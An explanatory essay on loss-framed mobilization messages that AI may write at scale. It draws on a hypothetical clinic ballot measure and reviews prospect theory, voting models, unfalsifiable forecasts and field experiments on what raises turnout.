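# AI-written warnings of loss in voter mobilization, and what election rules can do about them

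## What a warning of loss is, and why some forecasts cannot be shown false

A mobilization message aims to get people to vote, while a persuasion message aims to change whom or what they vote for. Campaigns often combine the two. They send mobilization messages by mail, phone, text and online advertisement, and many of these messages warn that the reader will lose something if the other side wins. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write thousands of versions of such warnings and fit each one to a particular reader. Rules against false statements work best on statements that somebody can check, but often nobody can check a warning about the future.

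In an invented example, voters in a county will decide on Measure 5, which would cap the county's property tax. The county helps pay for a public clinic. Opponents of the measure text the clinic's patients: "If Measure 5 passes, your clinic could close."

### Loss frames and gain frames

That text uses a loss frame, wording that presents an outcome as something the reader will lose or must avoid losing. A gain frame presents an outcome as something the reader will get or keep by acting, as in "Vote no on Measure 5 and keep your clinic open." Real campaigns write such pairs. Mann, Arceneaux and Nickerson (2019), in *Do Negatively Framed Messages Motivate Political Participation?*, tested two phone scripts before the 2010 general election in the United States. Callers asked people to get involved either to "improve the economy and enjoy clean air and clean water" or to "avoid job loss and protect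 clean air and clean water".

The two scripts are similar but make different claims, since an economy can improve while some people lose their jobs. In *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, Sahn, Stoker and Lerman distinguish equivalency framing, where two wordings state the same fact (80% of water samples passed, 20% failed), from emphasis framing, where the wordings emphasize different facts or arguments. They cite a review of 372 political framing experiments, only about 10% of which used equivalent wordings. So when one campaign script works better than another, the cause may be the loss wording, or it may be that people care more about jobs than about "the economy."

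### Why a loss might weigh more than a gain

The usual reason for expecting loss frames to work is loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. It belongs to prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, wrote the value a person puts on an outcome as a function of x, the change from a reference point, which is whatever the person treats as the starting position. With their median estimates the function is:

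v(x) = x^0.88, when x is zero or a gain

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88, when x is a loss

The 2.25 is the loss-aversion coefficient. Because the exponent is below 1, each additional dollar counts for a little less than the one before, which Tversky and Kahneman call diminishing sensitivity.

Suppose the clinic saves one reader $100 a year. If she counts the clinic as already hers, its closing is a loss of $100, which has a value of about −129 under the function. If she has not been counting on it, keeping it open is a gain of $100, with a value of about 58. Only her reference point differs between the two cases. A loss frame is meant to move that point so that she counts the clinic as already hers.

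This finding is famous, but it is less certain how far it applies to voters. The estimates came from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford who chose among money gambles. The median student would risk losing $100 only for an equal chance of winning at least about $202. Later work supports the general size of this effect. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean coefficient of 1.955. The average patterns in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) also fit diminishing sensitivity.

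But students are unusual in how they weigh losses. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, offered people a coin-flip gamble to win $10 or lose $12, which loses money on average. Only 28% of a student sample took it, against 60% of a representative sample of Americans. Across their surveys, about half of US adults were loss tolerant, meaning that they gave losses less weight than gains. Voters resemble the representative sample more than the students. Choices about gambles also can't show how strongly a person will feel about losing a public service such as a clinic, let alone whether that feeling will lead her to vote.

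People can also be persuaded by an argument without acting on it. *Loss-Framed Arguments Can Stifle Political Activism* (2019) reports that, in field and survey experiments on climate activism, loss-framed arguments could mobilize people less even when they were otherwise more persuasive.

### The decision to vote

Political scientists have a standard model for the step from caring to voting. Riker and Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, gave it its classic form. A person votes if

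pB + D − C > 0

Here p is the chance that her vote decides the result, B is the benefit to her if her side wins, C is the time and trouble of voting, and D is the value she places on voting as a duty, whoever wins.

A warning of loss is meant to raise B. It describes what the reader stands to lose, so that the gap between the two results looks wider. Huber, Gerber and colleagues (2022), in *Can Raising the Stakes of Election Outcomes Increase Participation?*, mailed Connecticut voters a plain reminder that appealed to D instead, by calling voting "a right and responsibility". The letter also gave polling hours, which lowers C slightly. Huber and colleagues point out that campaigns mostly talk about what is at stake, while field experiments have mostly tested appeals to duty and social norms.

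Aiming at B is a problem because the model multiplies B by the chance that one vote decides the election, which is very small. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, put the average American's chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election at 1 in 60 million. The chance is higher for a ballot measure, which has no electoral college and far fewer voters. Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, reports a proof by Toby Ord that the chance in a single-level contest cannot be much lower than 1 in the number of voters, unless the result is a foregone conclusion.

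*Voting as a Rational Choice* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2007) gives a formula for the chance that one vote decides a close race. If each side expects between 47% and 53% of the vote, that chance is about 1/(0.12n), where n is the number of people voting. If 100,000 people vote on Measure 5, the chance is 1 in 12,000. For the reader who stands to lose $100, pB is then less than one cent. If a loss frame makes her weigh the $100 2.25 times as heavily, pB rises to about two cents, which is still too little to get anyone to cross town to vote.

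Edlin and colleagues resolve this difficulty by assuming that people care about others. Suppose the county has 300,000 residents, the reader thinks the clinic is worth $10 to each of them, and she values a dollar to a stranger as much as ten cents to herself. B is now $300,000 and pB is $25, which is enough to make up for an hour spent voting. pB does not shrink in a larger electorate, because the number of people who benefit grows too. If this is right, a warning about what the county will lose should bring out more voters than a warning about what one reader will lose. That fits poorly with the idea that a message about "your clinic" is persuasive because it is personal.

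People may not reason this way. Tversky and Kahneman observed that people sometimes greatly overweight very small probabilities and sometimes ignore them, so the p a voter acts on may be far from 1 in 12,000. The duty term, D, raises a different objection, because it can account for any vote. Ordeshook (2006), looking back on *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, which he co-wrote, acknowledged the question of whether the paper had made voting rational only by making rationality a tautology. A warning about the clinic might also work through D, by making the reader feel she owes it to her neighbors to vote, and a turnout record alone would not show whether the warning worked through D or B. Edlin and colleagues reply that duty alone cannot explain why turnout rises and falls from one election to the next, which gives some reason to keep B in the account.

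### Four kinds of message that resemble each other

Campaign staff and journalists often use "fear appeal" or "negative message" for several things that the model keeps apart.

| Message | Example | What it tries to change |
|---|---|---|
| Loss frame | "Don't lose your clinic." | The weight the reader gives to B |
| Policy threat | "Measure 5 would cut the clinic's funding." | What the reader believes B to be |
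| Appeal to anger | "The landlords behind Measure 5 are robbing the sick." | An emotion, which has no term of its own |
| Warning of losing the race | "Yes on 5 is two points ahead." | p |

A policy threat is a claim that a harmful change is coming, and a writer can put it in a gain frame or a loss frame. "Vote no and keep your clinic open" contains the same threat as "Don't lose your clinic." Experiments do not always separate the threat from the frame. Mann and colleagues deliberately combined loss wording, general negativity and a defense of the status quo in their negative scripts, to make them as strong as theory allowed. That design is sensible for detecting any effect, but it cannot isolate the effect of the loss frame.

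Anger usually needs someone to blame, but negative wording alone can produce some. When Sahn and colleagues gave Americans the same fact in negative terms (the share of people with unsafe drinking water instead of the share with safe water), people reported more anger and worry. Support for policies to fix the problem did not depend on whether the policies were presented as reducing bad outcomes or increasing good ones.

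A warning that one's side is losing concerns how close the race is and need not mention the clinic. Riker and Ordeshook expected people who foresee a close result to put p higher. By that reasoning, "two points behind" should raise turnout and "twenty points behind" should lower it, even though the second is worse news.

### What puts a forecast beyond refutation

All political forecasts are hard to check. Jerit (2009) explains in *How Predictive Appeals Affect Policy Opinions* that few people, including experts, know exactly what a policy will do, and that its effects may take years or decades to arrive. Voters therefore get little feedback on who was right. An unfalsifiable forecast is one its author has worded so that no later event could show it to be false. Four features make a forecast harder to show false, and "If Measure 5 passes, your clinic could close" has three of them.

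The warning about the clinic is conditional on an election result that may not happen. If the measure fails, nobody will learn what would have happened to the clinic. In the American health care debate of 1993 and 1994, opponents of President Clinton's plan predicted "massive job loss", as Jerit recounts, and the White House answered that unemployment would change by no more than half a percentage point. Congress did not pass the plan, so even the forecast with a number in it was never tested. Warnings in mobilization messages are unusually hard to test, because a warning that succeeds in defeating the measure also prevents anyone from finding out whether it was true.

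A forecast of what will happen if a measure passes can be shown false once the measure passes, unless the forecast leaves out the date or amount. If a campaign warns that a clinic will close but gives no date, it can still say a year after the vote that the clinic has not closed yet. A forecast of "cuts" without a figure is just as hard to show false, because almost any budget contains a cut somewhere.

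The word "could" can also make a forecast impossible to show false. In Jerit's survey experiment on investing Social Security taxes in the stock market, critics warned that if investments perform poorly "you could end up with less money". Supporters replied that if investments perform well, you could end up with more. These statements are logically compatible, and both remain true whatever the market does. Jerit treats the reply as a direct rebuttal, which it is as rhetoric.

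The clinic text does not allege a hidden plan, as this warning does: "They plan to close your clinic, and they won't admit it until after the vote." This is a factual claim, since the plan either exists or does not, and a leaked memo could prove it true. But it is hard to prove false, because people with a hidden plan would also deny it or stay silent. If the measure passes and the clinic stays open, the campaign can say that exposure made the plotters back down.

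An unfalsifiable forecast can be honest. A careful county budget officer unsure what would happen might also write that the clinic "could" close. The sentence misleads when it makes readers think the closure is much more likely than the writer has grounds to believe. If the real chance is one in a thousand, "could" is accurate, but a reader who now expects the clinic to close has been deceived. There are some limits on how far a campaign can exaggerate the risk. Jerit notes that people do not believe the wildest predictions and that skeptical journalists act as a restraint. A forecast also rests on claims about the present that people can check, such as whether the county funds the clinic.

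### Three versions of the Measure 5 warning

Suppose the facts are these. The county pays a third of the clinic's costs. No official has proposed closing it, and the county board has held no vote on its future. The campaign can word its warning in three ways:

- **The "could" version:** "If Measure 5 passes, your clinic could close."
- **The dated version:** "If Measure 5 passes, the county will cut $2 million from your clinic and close it by June 30."
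- **The present-fact version:** "The county board has already voted to close your clinic if Measure 5 passes."

No event can refute the "could" version. The dated version can be shown false only if the measure passes and the clinic is still open on June 30, long after the vote. Before the election, a critic can ask where the $2 million comes from and may show that the campaign has no basis for it, but that doesn't show that the forecast is false. The present-fact version is false on the day the campaign sends it, and a critic can prove that with the minutes of the board's meetings. Yet any of the three could lead a reader to believe that a vote for Measure 5 is a vote to close the clinic. A campaign that fears a complaint about the present-fact version can switch to "could" and probably keep much of the effect.

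False statements about how to vote are another category. If a message gives Wednesday as election day when the polls open only on Tuesday, anyone can check it against the official notice, just as they could have checked the date and hours in the letter from Huber and colleagues. A reader who believes the message misses her chance to vote, whatever she thinks of Measure 5 or the clinic.

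## Field experiments on what raises turnout

A campaign can test whether a warning such as "your clinic could close" raises turnout by texting it to a random half of its list and then checking who voted in each half. Political scientists have run hundreds of trials like this since the late 1990s. Relatively few tested warnings of loss, threats or anger, but across the trials an ordinary letter or text message typically raised turnout by less than one percentage point. A claim that better wording could add ten points would therefore need strong evidence.

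### From random assignment to voting records

In the United States, researchers begin with the voter file, the official list of registered voters. It records which elections each person voted in but not how they voted. Researchers randomly assign people on the list to a group that will get a message or a control group that will not. After the election, they use the updated file to compare the two groups' turnout.

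Random assignment matters because campaigns choose whom to contact. As Gerber and Green explain in *Field Experiments on Voter Mobilization* (2016), campaigns favor people who already vote regularly, and those people would vote more often than others even if the contact did nothing. Surveys add another error, since people who wrongly remember voting also tend to wrongly remember hearing from a campaign. Rosenstone and Hansen used such surveys in 1993 to estimate that campaign contact raised turnout by about 10 percentage points, far more than most trials have found since.

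Many people in the message group never get the message, because they have moved or don't answer the door. The effect of assignment therefore understates what the message does to someone who receives it. The correction is a division:

effect among those reached = effect of assignment ÷ share reached

Suppose the opponents of Measure 5 pick 20,000 voters, send canvassers to a random 10,000 and leave the rest alone. Turnout is 40% among those left alone and 42% among those assigned a visit, so the effect of assignment is 2 percentage points. If the canvassers speak to 25% of their assigned voters, the effect among those reached is 2 ÷ 0.25, or 8 points. This calculation assumes that an unanswered knock has no effect on turnout and that no canvasser visits the control group by mistake.

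Comparing the people who answered the door directly with the control group can overstate the effect of canvassing, because people who are easy to find at home may also be more likely to vote. Suppose 56% of those who answered voted, compared with 40% of the control group. If 48% of those who answered would have voted without a visit, the canvassers caused only 8 points of the 16-point difference. For letters, texts and emails, researchers seldom know who read the message, so they usually report the effect of being assigned to receive it, whether or not it was read.

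### How many people a comparison takes

Two random groups will differ a little by luck, and a trial has to be large enough for a real difference to stand out. For two messages, the number of people needed per message is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is turnout and d is the difference the researchers hope to detect, both written as fractions. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. To detect a difference of half a percentage point between two messages when turnout is 50%, n is 7.84 × 0.5 ÷ 0.000025, or about 157,000 people per message.

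The Measure 5 campaign cannot run that test, because it would need about 314,000 voters and the county has only 300,000 residents, including children. Detecting a difference of 8 points takes only about 600 people per message, since the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. A local campaign can therefore learn whether visits work, but it is unlikely to learn from its own turnout data which of two similar texts works better.

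### Visits, calls, letters and emails

Door-to-door canvassing is among the strongest ordinary methods of raising turnout. In New Haven in 1998, Gerber and Green found that it raised turnout by 8 percentage points among those reached. In trials in six cities in 2001, the average increase was 7.1 points.

Two of the canvassing trials that Gerber and Green review resemble the Measure 5 campaign. In 2003 the community group ACORN canvassed in Kansas City for a ballot measure to preserve local bus service. Turnout was 29.1% in the 14 control precincts and 33.5% in the 14 canvassed precincts, where canvassers reached 62.7% of voters. This implies an increase of about 7 percentage points among those reached. In Phoenix, ACORN canvassed on a measure about the future of the county hospital, and turnout in one-voter households rose from 7.4% to 15.9%. Both campaigns could talk about a public service,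 but neither trial sent out other canvassers with a different message, so the results don't show how much talking about the bus service or the hospital contributed. Other canvassing for a cause has had no measurable effect on turnout, including a Los Angeles campaign on a "three strikes" sentencing measure.

How much phone calls raise turnout depends heavily on the caller. In a 2002 trial in Iowa and Michigan, commercial phone banks gained one vote for every 280 people they spoke to. In 2010, four phone banks each called more than 100,000 voters using the same conversational script. The two low-quality firms raised turnout by 0.2 percentage points among those reached, and the two better ones raised it by 0.9 and 1.4 points.

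Letters also raise turnout only slightly, by an average of about three-quarters of a percentage point across 85 studies, according to Gerber and Green. Letters arguing for a candidate or a cause do worse. An abortion-rights group sent five glossy mailings to voters who had told callers they were strongly pro-choice, and those voters turned out at a slightly lower rate than the control group. Another test, in 2014, found no effect from sending up to twelve mailers for Republican state legislative candidates. Gerber and Green conclude that giving people reasons to support one side tends not to raise turnout, though they add that most of these mailers focused on issues and candidates rather than on turnout. This is evidence against the idea that a campaign can raise turnout just by telling people what is at stake.

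Emails have mostly had no effect on turnout, and in one large trial they lowered it. On the morning before the 2016 presidential election, a political science professor emailed Florida voters under the subject line "Please Remember to Vote Tomorrow." The messages appealed to social norms about voting, and the research team expected them to raise turnout. Among 328,181 people who had not voted early in person, turnout was 78.7% in the control group and 0.53 percentage points lower among those assigned an email. The standard error was 0.17 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Among Black voters, the drop was about 2.2 points.

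The experiment could not show why turnout dropped. About 700 people wrote back, many in worried or anxious language, and the researchers' best guess is that an email from a stranger added to the stress of a hostile election. If they are right, a sender who tries to alarm people has more reason than most to check whether the messages lower turnout.

### Letters that put voters' records on display

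Letters that list voting records raise turnout far more than letters that only appeal to civic duty. *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (Gerber, Green and Larimer, 2008) reports a test of four letters before Michigan's August 2006 primary. Each letter went to 20,000 households, and turnout in a control group of 100,000 households was 29.7%. A stern appeal to civic duty raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points. The second letter added that researchers would be watching. The third listed the household's own voting record and promised an update after the election, and it raised turnout by 4.9 points. The fourth also listed the neighbors' records and raised turnout by 8.1 points, about as much as a conversation at the door.

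In the model of voting, the letters worked on D, the duty term, by adding the prospect that other people would find out whether the recipient had voted. They did not concern what the election would decide. Their central claims were true, and a recipient could check her own record from memory. The letters also caused resentment, and many households that received their neighbors' records called the number on the letter and asked to be taken off the list, according to J-PAL's *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States*. Gentler versions keep part of the effect. Letters thanking people for having voted before raised turnout by about 2.4 points in three different elections.

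A partisan version fared worse. In a 2014 trial that Gerber and Green mention, the letter set out the reader's voting record and then added a warning about the other party, urging Democrats and independents to vote because of the harm Republicans would do in power. It did not raise turnout, though this is a single trial. Gerber and Green suggest that readers took the letter for ordinary politics and did not stop to think about their duty to vote.

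### A texting trial with seven million people

Katherine Haenschen and her co-authors ran the largest published test of texting during the 2018 midterm elections, working with Vote.org, a nonprofit that registers and mobilizes voters. The study was published in *Political Behavior* in 2026. According to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026), it enrolled about 7.1 million people in more than two dozen states. The texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or 2.5 extra voters per thousand people.

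VoteAmerica's *We sent 25 million "cold" text messages and ran 16 different RCTs* gives results by message for what appears to be the same program, which raised turnout by an average of 0.26 points. In one comparison, a text that thanked people for being registered and reminded them that voting is a matter of public record raised turnout by 0.50 points. A text beginning "You have the power to influence this election!", which is close to an appeal to p (the chance of deciding the result), raised it by 0.26. The standard reminder raised it by 0.11, which might be due to chance.

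Other tests make this ranking less certain. In a separate test in Texas and Florida, the same standard reminder raised turnout by 0.50 points. Its effect therefore varied between tests by as much as the effects of the best and worst messages differed within a single test. Adding the names of the candidates for governor made no detectable difference. In a Mississippi runoff, the public-record message did no better than the reminder.

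*Don't Forget to Vote* reports that in a much earlier trial, in 2006, text reminders raised turnout by 3.0 points, twelve times the later figure. Campaign texts were a novelty then, which may explain part of the gap. The trial's size may explain some of the rest. If it split its 8,053 people evenly and about half voted, any estimate below roughly 2.2 points would not have been statistically significant by the usual test. When the real effect is small, a trial of that size can produce a significant result only if chance inflates the estimate.

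### The Connecticut letters on what local elections decide

The trial by Huber and colleagues comes closest to testing B, the benefit a voter sees in her side winning. Before Connecticut's municipal elections in November 2013, they drew up a list of 948,716 registered voters, one per household, and mailed a letter to 24,581 of them. Turnout among those who got no letter was 31%. Every letter contained the standard reminder about rights and responsibilities, and most added facts about local money.

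| What the letter added to the standard reminder | Turnout compared with no letter (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +1.2 |
| The town's own budget per resident | +2.7 |
| The average town budget per resident | +2.9 |
| Both budgets, with a comparison | +0.2 |
| The town's tax rate beside a lower state average | +4.2 |
| The town's tax rate beside a higher state average | +1.8 |
| The town's tax rate alone | −1.4 |
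| The lower state average alone | about 0 |
| The higher state average alone | +3.8 |

The budget letters said that deciding what to spend money on is among the most important things local officials do, and then gave the amount. For the tax letters, Huber and colleagues computed the state average in two ways so that they could make taxes look high or low without lying. The average across towns was $23.90 per $1,000 of assessed property value, while the average across residents was $28.18 because bigger towns tend to charge more. The researchers could therefore truthfully tell a resident whose town charged $26 that her taxes were either above or below average.

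The letter that made taxes look high raised turnout by over 2 points more than the one that made them look low, though a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. If the gap is real, a writer can change how many people vote just by choosing which true number to print.

Luck is also the main reason Huber and colleagues ask others to repeat the trial. They tested five messages that theory suggested might work, which meant five chances for a fluke. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 1%. At that threshold, the letters about the average budget and the high-looking taxes still beat no letter, but none beat the standard reminder. The researchers also could not explain why the higher state average seemed to raise turnout by 3.8 points on its own but only 1.8 with the reader's own rate beside it. They call for a trial that can detect a difference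 of about one point between letters. By the formula above, that takes some 34,000 people per letter at 31% turnout, more than they mailed in total.

Even if the effect holds up, it would be an effect of true, specific facts about the present, such as a town's budget in dollars. The letters did not predict what any candidate would do or warn of a future loss. Huber and colleagues note that messages that merely call an election important have often failed to raise turnout, and they designed their letters to supply what those messages lacked. Their result would give the Measure 5 campaign a reason to text "The county pays a third of your clinic's costs," but it offers little support for texting "Your clinic could close."

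### "Voting" or "being a voter"

Gain and loss versions of a message can differ by only a few words, and in one famous case from turnout research, a change that small had a large effect. In 2011 Bryan, Walton, Rogers and Dweck reported trials in which people answered ten survey questions just before an election. Half read questions about voting ("How important is it to you to vote?") and half about being a voter ("How important is it to you to be a voter?"). The theory was that the noun makes voting part of who a person is. In California in 2008, 95.5% of the "voter" group voted, against 81.8% of the other group. In New Jersey a year later, the gap was 11 points.

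The California trial had 88 people, so if the groups were equal in size, the 14-point gap comes to six voters. Earlier research had found smaller effects from stronger methods. Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016) note in *A field experiment shows that subtle linguistic cues might not affect voter behavior* that one ordinary nonpartisan letter raises turnout by about half a point and calls by volunteers raise it by about 2.9. They asked 4,468 people the same ten questions by phone before primaries in Michigan, Missouri and Tennessee. Turnout was 30.1% with the noun wording and 31.1% with the verb wording. A short standard reminder did better than either, raising turnout by 2.1 points compared with a call about grocery shopping.

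Three researchers from the original study reasonably objected that low-key primaries were the wrong place to look, because being a voter matters to people only in a prominent and close election. Gerber, Huber and Fang tested this in *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues* (2020). They asked the questions online the day before the 2016 presidential election, as in the original New Jersey trial, and committed to their analysis in advance. Among 2,219 registered voters in seven states, turnout was 75.9% with the noun, 78.5% with the verb and 77.8% with questions about shopping. None of the differences was statistically significant, and there was no sign that the noun helped in the three states with the closest races.

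These trials rule out a gain of 11 points but are far too small to rule out a gain of half a point. Similarly, asking people whether they expect to vote raised turnout by more than 20 points among 60 Ohio State students in 1984, but three larger trials later found effects of between −0.1 and 2.2 points. If a vendor reports a double-digit gain from changing "keep your clinic" to "don't lose your clinic," the first thing to ask is how many people were in the test.

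### One message among many

A well-run field experiment reliably measures how much one message, sent to a particular group in a particular election, changed the share who voted. People in the control group still see advertisements, hear from friends and get letters from both sides, so a small effect for one more text doesn't mean that the campaign as a whole achieved little. Adding up the effects of single messages doesn't give the effect of the whole campaign either, because later messages may add less than earlier ones. A 1999 trial in New Haven sent households up to eight mailings, and its results suggested that returns fall off after six.

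Rival messages cause a similar difficulty. If supporters of Measure 5 answer the clinic text with a warning about rising property taxes, a trial that randomizes only the clinic text measures its effect while voters are also receiving the reply. Researchers could learn how the two messages interact only if both sides randomized theirs, and opponents in an election have little reason to cooperate.

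Effects are also smaller when most people would vote anyway. A letter listing neighbors' voting records raised turnout by about 1 percentage point in a high-turnout election for governor of Wisconsin, compared with 8.1 points in the Michigan primary. VoteAmerica found that texts had no effect on people its data vendor rated as likely to vote. Even in low-turnout elections, a result may not replicate elsewhere. Two trials found that letters assuring people their ballots are secret raised turnout among recently registered nonvoters. But in *The effect on turnout of campaign mobilization messages addressing ballot secrecy concerns*, Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2017) found that similar letters had no effect in Mississippi.

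The voter file also doesn't show how a message changed the reader's beliefs. If the clinic text brings out 3 more voters per thousand and leaves 200 per thousand wrongly convinced that the county has decided to close the clinic, a turnout trial will record the extra votes but not the false beliefs.

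## Field experiments on loss, threat and anger

A warning such as "your clinic could close" makes a threat, words it as a loss and may anger the reader. Researchers have tested each of these elements in field experiments, usually with mild wording. Turnout typically differed by less than a percentage point between voters who received a loss version of a message and those who received a gain version. A few negative messages have raised turnout by more than a percentage point compared with no message. The clearest cases were messages about the reader's own voting record or a political opponent's pleasure, and none contained a prediction about a policy's effects.

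### Calls about jobs and clean water

The closest test of how loss wording affects turnout is the 2010 phone trial by Mann and colleagues, in which callers talked about either improving the economy or avoiding job loss. A nonpartisan charity made the calls in Illinois, Michigan, New York and Pennsylvania on the weekend before the election, as part of its own turnout program. The researchers assigned about 25,000 people to each script, and the callers reached about a third of them.

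Turnout was 37.2% among the 8,698 people who heard the gain script and 38.0% among the 8,419 who heard the loss script. The difference of 0.8 percentage points has a standard error of 0.7, so the real difference could plausibly be from about −0.6 to 2.2 points. Comparing only the people whom callers reached is fair because the scripts differed only after somebody had answered the phone. But the trial was too small to detect a true difference of 0.8 points, which would take about 57,000 people reached per script by the sample-size formula for comparing two messages.

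The trial also had a control group of 80,046 people who got no call. Compared with this group, turnout was 0.6 points higher among everyone assigned the loss script and 0.3 points higher among everyone assigned the gain script. Only the first effect was statistically significant, and barely. The 0.3-point difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance, so the trial doesn't show that the loss script works better. A consultant could still mislead a client by truthfully reporting that only the loss script had a significant effect.

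The warning in these calls was gentle. Callers did not say who might destroy jobs or what would happen if one side won, and they ended by asking people to pledge to fill out the whole ballot.

### Calls to a governor

People may forget a frame before they get to the polls, so Mann and colleagues ran three more trials in which people could act at once. An advocacy group phoned households it expected to share its views on environmental policy, read them one of two scripts and offered to connect the call to their governor's office. The table shows the share of people reached who accepted the offer.

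| Subject and date | Gain script | Loss script | Difference in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon pollution rule, December 2011 | 20.8% | 19.3% | −1.5 (2.5) |
| Waste pit rule, January 2012 | 20.2% | 26.0% | +5.8 (2.7) |
| Waste pit rule, April 2012 | 22.9% | 23.3% | +0.3 (1.9) |

The waste pit rule required oil and gas companies to dispose of toxic waste properly. Callers using the gain script said that with a strong rule "we can make sure our water is clean and safe." Callers using the loss script said that without the rule, the water was "at risk of irreversible contamination." The loss script did significantly better in January. Then the state postponed its decision, which let the researchers repeat the trial with the same scripts and about twice as many people. This time, the loss script's advantage almost disappeared.

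Mann and colleagues suspect that the January result was luck. Even if loss wording made no difference, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one significant result in four trials. Pooling all four, including the turnout trial, they estimate that the loss scripts had an advantage of 0.9 points, with a standard error of 0.8.

In the carbon pollution trial, callers using either script described the same threat, that the governor wanted to overturn a rule limiting pollution. They then talked about either creating jobs and improving the air (the gain script) or losing jobs and facing more wildfires and drought (the loss script). Because the threat was the same in both scripts, the trial tested only the effect of the frame. It cannot show whether the threat itself persuaded about a fifth of the people reached to take the unusual step of calling a governor.

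The charity and the advocacy group also limited how harsh the scripts could be, for legal and political reasons. Mann and colleagues argue that if negative framing needs harsher language to work, it cannot be a general tool, because campaigns are unlikely to use such language in normal politics. That seems too optimistic about normal politics, since Huber, Gerber and colleagues (2025), in *Field Experiments Invoking Gloating Villains to Increase Voter Participation*, say that much campaign communication now evokes democratic collapse or the trauma of extreme policies.

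### Loss frames that lowered participation

Warnings of loss can also backfire. Levine and Kline's *Loss-Framed Arguments Can Stifle Political Activism* reports a field experiment that used 100,708 emails to ask people to sign a petition about climate change. Framing the request around losses lowered the rate of signing, while framing it around gains raised it. In a follow-up survey experiment, the drop came from people who had recently experienced a health hardship.

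The proposed mechanism is that a warning of loss reminds readers of their own troubles. Someone who has just been ill, or is still paying for treatment, then feels she has less time, money or energy to spare for a public cause. In the model of voting, the warning raises both the benefit B and the perceived cost C.

If this is right, the opponents of Measure 5 are sending their warning to the people it is most likely to discourage. The clinic's patients have the most to lose if it closes, so a campaign with data about them would naturally target them with such a warning. But they are also more likely than their neighbors to have had a recent health hardship. Other campaigns that send loss frames to the people with the most at stake could have the same problem.

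The evidence for this is only suggestive. Researchers can't randomly assign health hardships, so people who reported one may have differed from the others in age, income or something else that affects how they respond. Signing a petition also differs from voting. Voting takes longer, but many people consider it a duty and may do it even when they feel worn down.

In an earlier trial, the effect of a threat depended on the action people could take. Miller and Krosnick (2004) compared a message that presented a possible policy change as a threat with one that presented a change as an opportunity. According to a Mann article about the four phone trials, the threat message made people less likely to send a postcard to the president but more likely to donate to a political organization. Campaigns see donations within hours and turnout only months later, so they may be tempted to choose the wording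 that raises more money, which in this trial was also the wording that produced fewer postcards.

### Losing a policy and losing a good voting record

The Environmental Voter Project, an American group that tries to turn environmentalists who seldom vote into regular voters, reports better results from messages based on loss aversion. Before Pennsylvania's primary in May 2022, it mailed a large card to 267,156 people who had voted in 2020 but seemed unlikely to vote in the primary. The card thanked them for voting in 2020 and continued, "Don't ruin your good voting record in 2022." A randomly chosen control group of 101,975 similar people did not get the card. The group's *May 2022 Experiment Testing the Impact of Loss Aversion Mail* estimates that the card raised turnout by 0.8 percentage points, or about 2,100 extra voters.

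With groups this large, the card almost certainly raised turnout, but it is much less clear that the loss wording was responsible. The card also told readers that voting records are public, a form of social pressure that raises turnout even without loss aversion. The group did not send a gain-framed card for comparison, and the address side of the card itself contained a gain frame, urging readers to "keep your good voting record" by voting. The increase of 0.8 points is also about what an ordinary letter achieves.

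The card raised turnout by 1.4 points among men and had no significant effect among women. The group concludes that messages like this one would work best if campaigns sent them only to men. But a general human dislike of losses would not obviously produce that pattern, so the result weakens the case that loss aversion explains the effect. The group was also testing its own program, so it had a reason to interpret the results favorably.

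Its later *Overview of Experiments Testing the Impact of Volunteer Postcards*, covering 2022 to 2025, includes six trials of handwritten postcards with a similar message. Three found turnout increases of 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 percentage points, though the 1.5-point increase was statistically significant only by a looser standard than the usual 5%. The other three also suggested increases, but each had fewer than 15,000 voters, too few for a clear result. The group calls these postcards the most reliable kind it has tested. However, the trials compared them with sending no postcard, not with sending a different postcard to similar people in the same election.

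These postcards were mostly gain-framed. In 2025 the front read "Thank you for voting in 2024," and on the back a volunteer wrote, "Keep your good voting record by voting in the 6/24 mayoral primary!" The Environmental Voter Project calls this loss aversion because the card gives readers something to value and then suggests they could lose it. That is a reasonable use of the psychology, but the trials support thanking people for a good voting record at least as much as they support warning them.

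The larger difference between these cards and the clinic text is how much the reader can do about the loss. Staying home is certain to change her voting record but hardly affects the clinic's future, because her vote has perhaps a 1 in 12,000 chance of deciding the result. Suppose she values the clinic at $100 and a good record at only $1, and a loss frame multiplies both values by 2.25. The clinic then adds about two cents to her reasons for voting, while the record adds $2.25, more than a hundred times as much. A threat to her record therefore avoids the main weakness of a threat about policy.

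The threat to a voter's record is also true and easy to check. The campaign doesn't have to forecast anything, since a registered voter who skips an election will have a gap in her record. For the same reason, success with these cards is weak evidence about whether a forecast such as "your clinic could close" would work. The Environmental Voter Project points out that it cannot send the cards to people with no recent vote to protect, or before a presidential election, which does not follow a higher-turnout one.

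### Hope and fear about turnout

Two trials directly compared a positive message about voting behavior with a negative one. *The Comparative Effectiveness on Turnout of Positively Versus Negatively Framed Voter Mobilization Appeals* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2017) describes calls made before the 2014 primaries in Michigan, Missouri and Tennessee. Some people heard how many eligible voters had voted in the last primary and that many people "hope" this high level of engagement will continue. Others heard how many had not voted and that many "fear" this low level will continue. Either number can be worked out from the other, so this comes close to equivalency framing.

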